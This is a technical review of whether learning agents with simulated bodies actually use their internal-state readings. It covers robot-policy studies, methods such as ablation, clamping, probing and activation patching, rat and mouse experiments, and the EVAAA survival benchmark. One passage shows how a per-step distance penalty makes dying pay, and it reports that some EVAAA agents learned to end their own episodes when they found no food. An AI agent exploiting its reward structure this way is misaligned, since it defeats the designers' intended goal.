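Lu and colleagues attribute this to the two inputs sharing an error during training. The network adds their contributions to predict an action, and the prediction error drives learning for both. When the gripper closes, only a few pixels change in the image, but the reading of the gripper's opening changes directly with the movement. The network can therefore reduce much of its error through the seven gripper readings, which leaves less error to train the visual part. Weakening the learning signal for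 the gripper readings at those moments made the two-input policies better than the vision-only ones, which supports this explanation.

In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) call this tendency "state-dominant bias" and tested it with a cue conflict on a real robot. The robot had to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere. They made the gripper close too early, so that its reading matched a successful grasp while the camera showed it was empty. In 46 of 50 trials, the robot carried on to the destination without the cup. When they set the robot's own readings to zero, it did so in 17 of 50 trials and went back for the cup in the other 33.

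Removing those readings also reduced success in ordinary runs from 70% to 40%, so they were useful as well as misleading. The 17 failures that remained can't have come from the gripper reading, so state-dominant bias is probably not the whole explanation. Li and colleagues' robot had probably learned that a closed gripper means a held cup because this was true in its training data.

Lu and colleagues' result counts against the idea that inputs get ignored simply because they are small. An agent can learn to rely on a few numbers more than a camera image if the numbers predict the right action more simply, or on the image more than a force reading if the image usually predicts well enough. It remains a conjecture that a homeostatic agent's energy reading gets ignored among its other inputs.

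An input may bring no benefit for reasons other than neglect. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026) compares two robot policies that have a touch sensor with vision-only versions. Touch didn't always help, sometimes because the sensor missed the contact and left the policy nothing to use, and sometimes because the policy reacted to a touch signal that didn't reliably indicate the state of the task. Xie and Correll (2025), in *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models*, note that a robot can often infer force from its other inputs, which would make a separate force reading redundant.

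### Episodes that start at the set point

If every episode starts at the set point, the agent may not experience large deficits during training. Whether it does depends on how fast the body burns energy and how long episodes last. In Yoshida's three-armed bandit, an agent that starts at the set point goes through every level of deficit in 20 steps without food, so even an untrained agent soon encounters all of them. In the two-dimensional field, energy falls by only 0.001 per step. If every episode there ended after 200 steps, then barring accidents no agent would have a deficit above 0.2.

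Starting every episode at the same energy level also makes it easier for a recurrent policy to work without the energy input, because it can track its energy accurately from that known level. If the starting level were random, the policy would need the input at least once to do this.

Lu and colleagues' robots are a loose parallel. Their gripper always started in the same place, while the objects moved from trial to trial. The gripper's position may therefore have indicated how far the task had progressed, which could have led the network to repeat a memorized movement. But they didn't vary the starting position, so their experiment can't show whether the fixed start contributed to the problem.

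In the food-sharing task, Yoshida and Man set both agents' energy at random at the start of each episode, but they didn't compare this with a fixed start. So it is also a conjecture that starting points affect whether a homeostatic agent uses its internal-state reading.

### Regulation that works too well

A successful agent keeps its energy close to the set point, which reduces what it can learn from its energy reading. In the linear example, with the reading as the only input, the agent learns the reading's weight at a rate proportional to the average of d². An agent whose deviations are around 0.05 therefore learns this weight 100 times more slowly than one whose deviations are around 0.5, unless the designer rescales the reading.

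The reward also varies less within the narrow band. With a squared drive and meals of 0.12 units, the immediate reward for a meal ranges from −0.0144 at no deficit to 0.0096 at a deficit of 0.1, compared with 0.2256 at a deficit of 1. Badly timed meals within the band therefore reduce the reward only slightly, so the training signal for correcting them is weak.

Liu and colleagues give a similar reason why their robots make little use of force input. Force stays near zero for long periods when the arm isn't touching anything, so it doesn't help the network distinguish one moment from another. The problem could be worse for a well-regulated agent, because it may go thousands of steps without a large deficit, while nearly every demonstration in the robot tasks includes contact.

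However, the agent has to learn to regulate its energy before it can stay in a narrow band. If it does this by reading its energy level, ignoring the reading would let its energy drift again, and the lost reward would push the agent back toward using the reading. It might still forget how to respond to a large deficit if it only experienced severe hunger early in training, because *PPO* (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm that Yoshida and Man use, discards each batch of experience after learning from it. If the agent instead regulates its energy with a clock, staying in the narrow band removes the deficits that would have taught it to use the reading. Both possibilities are conjectures, and they predict different failures. The first agent would respond well to small deficits but perhaps not to large ones, while the second would respond to neither.

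### From robot arms to simulated bodies

The robot policies discussed here learned from demonstrations, whereas a homeostatic agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. If it ignores its energy reading and starves, its reward falls, and training can correct the mistake. The robot results are therefore most relevant where ignoring the reading does not lower the agent's reward during training.

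Energy also differs from gripper position in how well it predicts the next action. A robot's next movement usually continues its last one, so its current position and recent motion are a good guide to what it should do next. Lu and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that policies given such readings confuse them with the action they have to predict. In Yoshida and Man's row and field environments, energy falls by a few thousandths per step and gives little indication of whether to turn left or right. It is therefore less likely to dominate vision as the gripper readings did.

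Homeostatic agents often also use their internal-state reading to estimate future reward. In Yoshida and Man's network, errors in that estimate also train the layers that feed the policy, which favors passing the energy reading through those layers. A homeostatic network is therefore less likely to discard the reading altogether than Li and colleagues' robot policy, which does not estimate future reward. But the homeostatic agent could still ignore the reading when choosing actions.

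## How can one test whether the policy uses the input?

The most direct way to test whether a policy uses an input is to change the input and see whether the agent acts differently. The several ways of doing this support different conclusions, because some also change the agent's training, body or memory. Many recent tests come from robotics, where a policy receives camera images and a written instruction. If a scene always appears with the same task during training, the robot can do the task without using the instruction, much as a homeostatic agent can eat on a schedule without using its internal-state input.

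### Removing the reading

In an *ablation before training*, the experimenter trains one group of agents with the reading and an otherwise identical group without it. *LangForce* (2026) reports such a comparison for written instructions. Over 24 robot tasks, a policy trained on camera images alone succeeded 44.6% of the time, and one that also had instructions succeeded 47.8%.

The small gap shows that these tasks hardly require instructions. It doesn't show whether the policy trained with instructions used them, since the two policies are separate networks and may solve the same task differently. For example, a homeostatic agent trained without an energy reading might count its meals, while an agent trained with the reading might use it, and both could live equally long.

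A large gap can also be misleading. A reading that improves the value estimate also improves training, because the algorithm judges each action against that estimate. The agents with the reading could therefore end up with better policies that ignore it when choosing actions. Adding a third group, in which only the value estimate receives the reading, would test for this.

An *ablation after training* removes the input from a trained agent without changing its weights. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a robot policy that had learned to put salad dressing in a basket. When the experimenters replaced its instruction with a string such as "xxx", the robot made almost the same movements.

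However, a strong reaction to a blank input doesn't prove that a policy uses what the input normally contains. A network input always has some value, and the policy may be reacting to the value the experimenter put there. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that two robot policies reacted strongly to an empty instruction but were comparatively insensitive to abstract rewording and to the names of absent objects.

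Blanking an energy reading is harder still, because zero is often a meaningful value. The set point in Yoshida's task is 0, so zeroing the reading gives the agent the same input it would get if its energy were exactly at the set point. If it normally eats more when its energy is low, it will eat at one fixed rate while its real energy drifts. An agent that eats at random moments at exactly the right rate survives about 290 steps on average, so a 100-step test could easily show no harm even if the agent depends on its reading.

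In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) discuss the same choice for experimenters who overwrite activity inside a network. They consider the average value slightly better than zero, because zero has no special meaning there, and generally prefer values copied from another run. For an energy reading, the average is hardly an improvement, because a well-regulated agent's average energy is close to the set point.

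### Clamps and shifts

An *input clamp* holds the energy reading at a chosen value while the body's actual energy level keeps changing. A *body clamp* holds the actual energy level fixed, so the reading still matches it. A *shift* adds an amount to either the reading or the actual energy level. The table shows what three hypothetical agents with a set point of 0 would do. The meal counter starts from a known energy level and detects its meals through its other inputs.

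| Manipulation | Acts on its reading | Counts its meals | Eats by a clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| reading clamped at −0.4 | eats until it dies of surplus | no change | no change |
| body clamped at −0.4 | eats at every chance | no change | no change |
| 0.3 added to the reading | energy settles 0.3 lower | no change | no change |
| body loses 0.3 and the reading follows | eats extra until it recovers | stays 0.3 too low | stays 0.3 too low |
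| extra meal of 0.12, hidden from the reading | stays 0.12 too high | skips a meal | stays 0.12 too high |

Real agents may mix these strategies, and adding a constant to the reading can measure the mixture. Suppose that an agent acts on an estimate that gives weight w to the reading and 1 − w to an accurate meal count. If its true energy is x and the experimenter adds b to the reading, the estimate is

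```
w(x + b) + (1 − w)x = x + wb
```

The agent brings this estimate to the set point of 0, so its real energy settles at −wb. If adding 0.3 to the reading lowers the energy by 0.06, then w is 0.2.

Clamping the energy input of a recurrent policy also removes the rise that normally follows a meal. Yoshida's agents probably find the food by these rises, so they might keep searching at any clamped value. If such an agent starved, the experimenter would learn that it uses changes in energy to locate food, but not whether it eats more when hungry. Comparing two clamp values, such as −0.4 and 0.1, removes part of the problem because the reading is constant in both.

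Adding a constant to the reading preserves every rise and fall except when the constant is introduced, because a sudden jump of 0.3 looks like two and a half meals at once. Adding it from the first step of an episode avoids the jump, but also misleads an agent that reads its energy once and then counts meals. The experimenter can avoid both problems by increasing the offset by 0.002 per step for 150 steps, which is a small change compared with the 0.05 units the body burns per step.

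The test values also need to be ones that the agent experienced in training. A living agent in Yoshida's task always has an energy between −1 and 1, so its response to a reading of −5 shows only how the network extrapolates. If the agent spent most of its training within 0.1 of the set point, even −0.8 is unfamiliar, and a failure to respond to it is weak evidence about how the agent responds to small deficits. An experimenter can record the readings during training to see which values were common.

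A body clamp keeps the reading consistent with the rest of the body and keeps the agent alive while the experimenter observes it at one energy level. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the reading, because the agent may have other cues to its state. In Yoshida and Man's two-dimensional field, for example, an agent can't move when its energy is below −0.7, so it could infer its state from its failed movements. The clamp also makes the drive-reduction reward zero at every step, which matters if the agent receives its reward as an input.

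An experimenter can clamp the body's state and the agent's reading of it independently, each at low or high. If eating tracks the reading in all four combinations, the agent uses the reading. If eating tracks the body's state instead, the agent gets the information from another source.

### Readings from other moments

To avoid artificial values, an experimenter can use readings from other moments in the agent's own runs. The experimenter records a run and saves the network's memory from just before each reading arrives. The experimenter then restores the memory and the view of the outside world from one moment, but feeds in a reading from another. Any change in the action probabilities must come from the reading.

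Each borrowed energy reading is realistic on its own, but it may conflict with the LSTM's memory. For example, an LSTM that has just processed three meals might receive a starving agent's reading. Swapping in a new reading at every step makes the mismatch worse, because energy then jumps in ways it never would in a real run. A continuous stretch of readings from another run changes realistically, but it follows the timing of that run's meals. The experimenter can borrow readings from moments with similar recent meals, but these will also be close to the true readings, which makes an effect harder to detect.

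Swapping a reading can also leave the action unchanged even when the policy uses that reading. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with two logic gates, and the same argument applies to an energy reading. Suppose an agent eats if its energy is low *or* the clock shows mealtime. When both are true, replacing the low reading with a high one changes nothing, because the clock alone is enough to make the agent eat. The experimenter has to start from a moment when energy is high and the clock doesn't show mealtime, then replace the high reading with a low one.

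If the agent instead eats only when its energy is low and food is in view, a low reading has no effect when no food is in view. Giving a high reading to a hungry agent in front of food would show whether it uses the input.

In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, *noising* disrupts one part of a run in which the behavior occurs, to test whether that part is necessary for the behavior. *Denoising* restores one part of a disrupted run, to test whether that part is sufficient to bring the behavior back. A homeostatic agent with a reliable clock may well have learned an *or* rule, in which either the clock or the internal-state reading is enough to trigger the behavior. If removing the reading has no effect, that alone is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignores it.

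### When the cue and the body disagree

In a *cue conflict*, the internal state and a cue correlated with it during training indicate different actions. For example, an agent that was always hungry at dawn during training could be tested at dawn with a full store, or at midday with an empty one.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on four robot policies. The researchers kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different visible object. In simulation, the robots went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in at most 13%.

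The policies still responded to language, though. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, success on one group of tasks fell from at least 97% to at most 12% for all four policies. An input can therefore affect behavior even if the policy follows a different input when the two conflict. Conversely, *LA4VLA* (2026) describes a policy that seemed to follow its instructions but could no longer reliably tell opposite instructions apart once the experimenters replaced the matching images.

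The same policy may also use an input in one situation and ignore it in another. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, trained one robot policy on two kinds of scene. It completed the instructed task in 98% of trials when only the instruction identified the task, but in none when the layout indicated a different task. A homeostatic agent might use its energy input only when no clock is available, so a conflict test needs a companion test without the competing cue.

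A second type of policy obeyed the conflicting instruction in 28% of trials and completed neither task in 42%. An experimenter who records only whether the robot obeyed could easily mistake those failures for reliance on the layout. For a homeostatic agent, it's worth recording whether it eats, rests or wanders when its energy and the clock disagree.

Xie and Alanwar also compared six vision-language models with an ideal observer that weights each cue by its reliability. The models adjusted their weights in the right direction, but by only 11% to 82% of the ideal amount. A simulated energy reading is normally exact, so it should get all the weight when it disagrees with a clock. An agent whose clock was just as accurate throughout training had no opportunity to learn to favor the energy reading.

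### Measuring the effect

Most of these tests produce pairs of action distributions that differ only in the reading. A convenient measure of the difference is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. Let x be a situation from a real run, including the outside input and the memory from before the reading, and let h and h′ be two readings. The calculation compares each distribution with their average M:

```
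M = ½ [ π(·|x,h) + π(·|x,h′) ]

JSD(x) = ½ KL( π(·|x,h) ‖ M ) + ½ KL( π(·|x,h′) ‖ M )

where KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_a P(a) log₂ [ P(a) / Q(a) ]
```

The use score is the average of JSD(x) over many situations. It is 0 if the reading never changes the action probabilities and 1 bit if the two readings always lead to different actions. If someone picked h or h′ by tossing a coin, JSD(x) would be the information that a single action gives about which reading was picked.

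The divergence is the same in both directions, so an agent that eats less when hungry scores as high as one that eats more. A separate need score has to measure direction:

```
need score = average over x of [ π(food | x, hungry) − π(food | x, sated) ]
```

With several needs, the experimenter can change one reading at a time and check that low energy favors food and low hydration favors water.

The following invented numbers give the probability that an agent goes to food, with and without an external cue that accompanied hunger in training. The agent's only other action is to stay away.

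| | Cue present | No cue | Effect of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Sated | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Effect of the state | 0.07 | 0.07 | |

The need score is 0.07, so the agent uses its reading in the right direction, but the cue has about eight times the effect. When the two conflict, the agent usually follows the cue, going to food with probability 0.85 when sated with the cue present and 0.35 when hungry without it. An experimenter who compared only the two usual combinations, hungry with the cue and sated without it, would see probabilities of 0.92 and 0.28 and might attribute the whole difference of 0.64 to hunger.

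The divergence between hungry and sated is 0.0088 bits with the cue and 0.0041 bits without it, an average of 0.0065. The divergence between cue and no cue averages 0.267 bits, about 41 times as much. This ratio is larger than the previous one because divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference in probability when that difference is small.

The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. Measured in probability, the state has the same effect with and without the cue. But in log-odds, the units a network usually uses to compute its choices, the effect is 0.71 with the cue and 0.33 without it, so hunger seems to matter about twice as much when the cue is present. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that different metrics and ways of corrupting an input could lead to very different interpretations of the same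 network.

A small score doesn't necessarily mean that the reading is unimportant, because a small correction at every step can add up. Take an agent in Yoshida's body that always knows where the food is. Let it try to eat with probability 0.498 when its energy is below the set point and 0.428 when it is above. The difference is again 0.07. Each attempt adds 0.108 units on average, so energy drifts back toward the set point by μ = 0.108 × 0.035 = 0.0038 per step. With a variance of σ² = 0.0035 per step, the diffusion approximation gives an average survival time of

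```
τ = (1/μ) [ (e^a − 1)/a − 1 ],   a = 2μ/σ² ≈ 2.16
  ≈ 670 steps
```

A state effect of seven percentage points therefore more than doubles the 290 steps that an agent averages when it times its meals at random.

Averaging over situations can also hide a strong effect, because in many situations from real runs, no food is within reach and the reading makes no difference to the next action. The experimenter can report a separate score for situations in which the agent can choose between eating and something else. To catch delayed effects in a recurrent policy, the experimenter can replay a recorded stretch of outside input with altered readings and compare the action probabilities at each step. If the agent acts freely during the test, its first different action changes what it senses next, so later differences no longer come from the reading alone.

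### Finding energy inside the network

Another approach is to look for the energy level in the network's internal activity with a *probe*, a simple formula, often linear, fitted to predict a quantity from that activity. Jiang and colleagues fitted linear probes to their robot policies. The probes accurately identified which object the instruction named, but the robots rarely picked that object up.

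In a homeostatic agent, the value estimate offers an easy explanation for such a result. Suppose that two units in the LSTM carry the energy e and a clock signal c, and that the network computes

```
value estimate  = 2e + c
tendency to eat = 3c
```

A probe can recover the energy level e perfectly even if changing e has no effect on the agent's tendency to eat. The energy level also needn't come from the interoceptive input, because a recurrent network might have calculated it by counting meals.

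A probe may also succeed because it learned the task itself. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a control for this by Hewitt and Liang, who assign random labels to words and subtract the probe's accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real task. This makes the probe's success better evidence that the network encodes the information, but doesn't show that the network uses it.

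*Amnesic Probing* (2020) shifts attention from what a probe can extract to what influences behavior. The experimenter removes the information that the probe found and measures what changes. If w is the direction that a linear probe uses and z is the network's activity, the edited activity is

```
z̃ = z − [ (w·z) / (w·w) ] w
```

Other directions may carry the same information, so the experimenter fits new probes and repeats the removal. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists four checks: that the network contains the information, that removing it lowers performance, that removing an equal amount of random information lowers performance less, and that adding the information back nearly restores performance.

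Correlated cues can also make the result misleading. If energy always followed the clock in the data used to fit the probe, the probe might predict energy partly from the clock unit. Removing the probe's direction would then disrupt the clock signal, and the agent would eat differently even if it never used its energy reading. The experimenter therefore needs to fit the probe on data in which energy and clock vary independently.

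*Activation patching* inserts information into the network, whereas amnesic probing removes it. The experimenter runs the network once with a hungry energy reading and once with a sated one, keeping all other inputs the same, and copies part of the activity from the hungry run into the sated run. If the agent then becomes more likely to eat, the copied part carries information that can produce hungry behavior. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), removal tests whether the information matters to the behavior, while patching tests whether it is enough to produce the behavior.

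The size of the patch affects what the test can show. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), experimenters can patch whole layers, single neurons or particular directions in the activity. In Yoshida and Man's network, the actions depend entirely on the LSTM's output, so copying all of it from a hungry run reproduces the hungry agent's action probabilities. Copying only the direction that represents energy is more informative. The experimenter can also exclude influence through the value estimate by altering only the connection from the LSTM to the action probabilities, which Heimersheim and Nanda call *path patching*.

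*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that patching can fail because a copied value may not fit its new context or a second circuit may do the same job. It says strong evidence requires that copying the activity restores the behavior, disabling the circuit removes the behavior, a simplified circuit can replace the original, and these results hold on examples not used to find the circuit. For a plain energy reading, changing the input is simpler and is enough to show whether the policy uses it. Patching adds information about how the input affects the agent's actions, for example whether they depend on a meal count that the agent keeps in memory.

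If the agent sees its energy only as a bar on a screen, an experimenter could use a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the agent's choice. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) points out that people make these maps by changing pixels but use them to support claims about the state of the game. Blurring the bar changes the picture without setting the energy to any particular level, so it has the same problem as a blank instruction.

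### Tests on rats and mice

*Outcome devaluation* is a standard psychological test of whether an animal acts on its present need or on what it learned earlier. An animal learns an action that earns a food, and the experimenter then feeds it that food until it wants no more. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* explains that the animal is acting for the goal if it stops working for the food on the first occasion afterward. If it stops only on a later occasion, it may have learned to do so from eating the food when it didn't want it.

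Feeding an animal to fullness changes its state, but it also lets the animal experience that food while full. Bernard Balleine separated these two effects in 1992. According to *Animal emotion*, he trained well-fed rats to press a lever for foods that were new to them, then made some of them hungry and tested them without delivering any food. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. Rats that had already eaten one of the foods while hungry did adjust their pressing. *On the origin of the reward function* describes a reverse version, in which rats learned to press while hungry and some then ate their fill. Burton and Balleine (2022) report in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* that such rats don't press less right away either.

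The rats' bodies did register the change, since it directly affected other responses. Burton and Balleine say that responses to a signal for food change as soon as hunger does. So an animal or an agent can use its internal state for one kind of behavior and not for another.

The parallel with agents is limited. A rat can taste the food in its new state and learn the food's new value, while an agent with fixed weights can adjust only through its memory. Most agents also experience food at many energy levels during training, so they have already had the experience that Balleine's hungry rats lacked. An agent that stayed near its set point throughout training would be closer to those rats.

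Burton and Balleine write that changes in need directly affect habits, whereas Keramati and Gutkin concluded that habits must be relearned. Both could be right if hunger strengthens all habits at once, a proposal that Keramati and Gutkin discuss.

Sommer, Münster and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Motivational Downshifts on Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Rats*, found that state and cue can affect behaviour separately. A signal for a particular food makes a rat press more on the lever that earns that food. Devaluing a food just before the test markedly reduced lever pressing overall but left the signal's effect intact. The cue's effect is also the same size in both states in the invented table. But the rats' signal predicts food, not hunger, so it isn't correlated with internal state the way a clock that tracks an agent's energy is.

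Laboratory animals almost never run short of sodium, but a drug can deplete it quickly, so researchers can test an animal in a state it has never been in. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that normal rats stopped licking a salty solution, while sodium-depleted rats licked it vigorously. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, depletion also changes a cue for the salty taste from negative to positive. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* adds that rats change their salt-seeking even if they have never been depleted before, so the change can't come from memories of what salt was worth in that state.

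Lowering a simulated agent's energy without any external cue is a similar test, but a failure to respond would be weaker evidence that the policy ignores its energy input. Rats inherit a response to sodium loss, while an agent's network learns its responses only through training. If the drop takes the energy outside the trained range, the network may not respond sensibly, even if it uses the input within that range.

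An animal's choice may also depend on what it expects a food to do to its body. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, note that sodium-depleted rats like lithium chloride as much as sodium chloride, probably because the two taste alike. Their simulated rats estimate from taste how much a drink will raise their sodium, and correct the estimate by a fraction of the error after each drink. Changing a food's effect on an agent's body without changing how the food looks therefore tests the agent's knowledge of the food as well as its use of internal state.

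The closest animal equivalent of an input clamp is to stimulate hunger neurons in a well-fed mouse. AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus become more active as an animal goes without food. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* used light to activate them for an hour in fed mice, with no food present. When food arrived, the mice ate nearly as much as after a night without it. Every mouse did this on its first trial, so the response didn't have to be learned, and mice without the light-sensitive protein didn't show it. In *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, sated mice with their heads held still also licked more for liquid food during stimulation.

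More eating doesn't by itself prove that the stimulation imitates hunger. Siemian, Arenivar and colleagues (2021) trained mice to respond one way when fasted and another way when sated. Activating AgRP neurons in sated mice produced the fasted response, but activating the neurons they tested in the neighboring lateral hypothalamus didn't produce a hunger-like state. Only AgRP activation made the mice eat specifically for calories. The need score is meant to give tests on agents the same kind of specificity, which they also need.

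An agent's energy reading is also a much purer signal of its internal state than AgRP neuron activity. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* reports that these neurons stop firing within seconds when a hungry animal sees or smells food, often before the first bite. Because they combine information about the body and the outside world, and are inside the brain, stimulating them resembles activation patching as much as an input clamp.

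The timing of the stimulation can also be unnatural. In *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat*, the experimenters stimulated the neurons either just before a meal, as in natural hunger, or throughout it. Lean mice ate similar amounts either way, but the paper cites earlier work in which stimulation during the meal drove mice to eat more than natural hunger does. Similarly, an agent whose reading stays at "starving" while it eats may eat more than it ever would from real hunger.

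## What do the tests in the EVAAA survival benchmark show?

EVAAA (Essential Variables in Autonomous and Adaptive Agents) is a three-dimensional virtual world in which an agent has to find food and water, stay warm and avoid injury. Lee et al. built it to train agents in one set of environments and test them in others. Two of the tests are directly relevant to whether agents use their internal-state inputs. In one, the agent chooses between two resources, and in the other, its internal state suddenly changes. In a separate ablation, agents trained without their internal variables reportedly failed altogether. This suggests that agents need these variables to learn, but neither the ablation nor the reported test results establish whether a trained agent uses them when it acts.

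### A body with four variables

The four variables are satiation, hydration, body temperature and damage. Each reportedly drifts over time and jumps after an event such as a meal, and the episode ends if any of them leaves its viable range. Lee et al. derive the whole reward from these variables, so the agent earns nothing just for reaching food.

At every step, the agent reportedly receives the four internal values, a 64-by-64-pixel color image, nine temperature readings from its surroundings, ten numbers for smell and ten for collisions. The internal values are therefore 4 of the 12,321 input numbers. The agent can stand still, walk forward, turn left, turn right or eat.

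Some of the outside inputs also carry information about the body. EVAAA puts into practice the proposal in *Life-inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2023) to treat internal state as context. That paper describes body temperature as separate from the outside temperature but affected by it. An agent with a memory could therefore estimate how cold it is from the temperatures it has walked through. It could also estimate its damage from its collisions, much as the meal counters described earlier keep track of their energy.

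The reward reportedly comes in two versions. One is the familiar drive reduction, with squared deviations from the set points. The other is a penalty at every step for the distance from the set points, with each deviation divided by the largest deviation the body allows:

```
drive reduction:    r = D(h_t) − D(h_{t+1}),   D(h) = Σ_i (h_i − h_i*)²

distance penalty:   r = − √( Σ_i [ (h_i − h_i*) / δ_i ]² )
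```

Here h_i is one internal variable, h_i* its set point and δ_i its allowed deviation. The two versions give an agent different incentives about dying. Suppose that training counts nothing after an episode ends, that the discount factor γ is 0.99, and that an agent can't find food and is stuck at a distance of 0.5. Under the distance penalty, if the agent lives forever, its discounted penalties add up to 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. If it dies within 20 steps, the total is only about 18, even if its distance is 1 the whole time. Unless the designer adds a penalty for death, the agent does better by dying. Drive reduction gives no such incentive, because it counts the drive at death as if the deprivation were permanent.

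In one EVAAA test, a Y-shaped maze, some agents reportedly ended their own episodes when they couldn't find food, as they had learned to do in training. Those runs would count as failures under a survival score, but the agents could be using their internal variables to decide when to end an episode.

### Levels, algorithms and people

Training reportedly has four levels of increasing difficulty. The first is an open field with resources. The second adds bonfires, rocks and bushes, and landmarks that show where the resources are. The third has partial walls. In its second stage, level 3-2, all the food in an episode appears in one randomly chosen region. The fourth adds a predator and a day-night cycle that changes the temperature, the visibility and the predator's behavior.

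The levels offer different cues. A landmark helps an agent find food but doesn't indicate whether the agent is hungry, while nightfall predicts that its body will get colder. An agent from the fourth level might therefore go to a fire because it is dark, without using its temperature reading. An experimenter could check this by making the agent's body cold at noon.

The EVAAA tests compared three algorithms, two of which, DQN and PPO, have appeared in earlier experiments. The third, DreamerV3, learns a model of its environment and practices in it. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes this practice as imagining future scenarios, and reports that a single configuration of DreamerV3 outperformed specialized methods on more than 150 tasks. Eight people also went through EVAAA's training and tests.

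A secondhand account of the experiments gives rankings but no success rates:

| | In training | In the unseen tests |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | learned the first stage of level 1 faster than DreamerV3, then failed beyond it | below DreamerV3 |
| PPO | survived only in the first stage of level 1 | below DreamerV3 |
| DreamerV3 | survived longest across the levels, with a sharp drop beyond level 3-2 | best of the three, but uneven |
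| eight people | completed the same training | close to perfect in every test |

All three algorithms reportedly did better on the complex levels if they trained on the easier ones first. But training on harder levels didn't steadily improve the test results. Success in the two-resource choice test and the collision-avoidance test went up with some levels but not others.

The ranking may reflect more than how well each agent uses its body's signals, because DreamerV3 also has a memory and a model of the world, which help an agent find its way back to water it can no longer see.

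The human scores show that people can solve the tests, but they don't show what the agents lack. People already know to drink when they are thirsty and can recognize a pond at a glance, while the agents had to learn both. With only eight people, the scores are also imprecise. If each person took a test once and all succeeded, a true success rate of 69% would still produce that result about one time in twenty.

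### Choosing between two resources

In the choice test, according to AlphaGalileo, agents must choose between competing resources based on their current needs. A hungry agent should go to the food and a thirsty one to the water.

Training may give them little reason to learn this. Take an agent that lacks 0.6 units of hydration and 0.4 of satiation, and let each resource restore 0.2. With squared deviations, the water is worth 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 and the food 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. If the agent takes only one, choosing by need pays well. But if both are nearby and it takes the second one 20 steps after the first, then with γ = 0.99 the two orders earn

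```
water first:  0.20 + 0.99²⁰ × 0.12 ≈ 0.298
food first:   0.12 + 0.99²⁰ × 0.20 ≈ 0.284
```

The right order brings only 5% more, though the quantities are invented and the difference would be larger if deaths were counted. An agent in an open field could do nearly as well by taking whatever is closest, as long as it never gets near a fatal limit. It would then enter the choice test without having learned to choose by need.

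An agent could plausibly fail the test because it doesn't use its internal-state inputs. It could also use them but be unable to tell the two resources apart or reach them in time. Or it may do all of these things in its training environment but fail the test because the scene looks different.

A success rate doesn't separate how often an agent reaches a resource from how often it picks the one it needs. An agent that reaches a resource in 90% of trials and picks the needed one half the time succeeds in 45% of trials. So does an agent that reaches a resource in only 50% of trials but picks the needed one 90% of the time, although only the second agent chooses better than chance. Success also doesn't show that an agent chose the needed resource, because an agent with time to visit both will get it anyway.

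The most useful extra measurement is which resource the agent goes to first in pairs of runs that start from the same position with the needs swapped. Everything outside the body is then identical, so an agent that goes to water when thirsty and to food when hungry must be using its internal variables. If the agent is recurrent, both runs should also start with the same memory. Two further runs would test the other explanations. One would have only the needed resource present, and the other would swap the needs in the familiar training terrain.

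| Why the agent fails | Only the needed resource, test scene | Needs swapped, test scene | Needs swapped, training terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ignores its need | reaches it | makes the same choice | makes the same choice |
| It can't perceive or reach the resources | often misses it | often reaches neither | often reaches neither |
| The surroundings are unfamiliar | may miss it | may not switch | switches |

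Agents trained beyond the first stage of level 1 reportedly sometimes set off toward the wrong resource and then turned around, which weakly supports the second explanation. Their sense of smell could account for the turn. It reportedly adds up the odors of nearby resources, each divided by its distance. At 5 units from both food and water, the two odors are 0.20 each. If the agent walks 2 units toward the food, with the water directly behind it, the food's odor rises to 0.33 and the water's falls to 0.14. A thirsty agent that mistook food for water in the image could therefore use smell to correct its course.

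This is only a conjecture, and an agent that inspects both resources in every trial would also turn around often. If the thirsty agent turns back from food and the hungry one from water in the swapped runs, the detours depend on need.

The same method would make a third test more informative, in which the agent weighs a resource against the risk of injury. Suppose that a meal restores 0.2 units and causes 0.1 units of damage. With squared deviations, the meal raises the immediate reward only if the hunger deficit exceeds 0.175 when the agent already has 0.1 units of damage. At 0.5 units of damage, the threshold is 0.375. An agent with a deficit of 0.3 should therefore take the meal when nearly unhurt and leave it when badly hurt. If it always takes the meal, it may be willing to risk injury, hungry, or just drawn to food, and we can't distinguish these explanations from one run.

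### A sudden change in the body

EVAAA's goal-revision test comes closer to showing whether agents use their internal-state inputs. The agent's internal state changes abruptly, and the agent has to abandon one goal for another. The inputs change along with the internal state.

Counting meals or following a clock doesn't help an agent respond to such a shift. If the agent turns from food to water soon after its hydration drops, and doesn't do so in otherwise identical runs without the drop, it has used its hydration reading. This inference holds only if nothing else in the scene changes when hydration drops.

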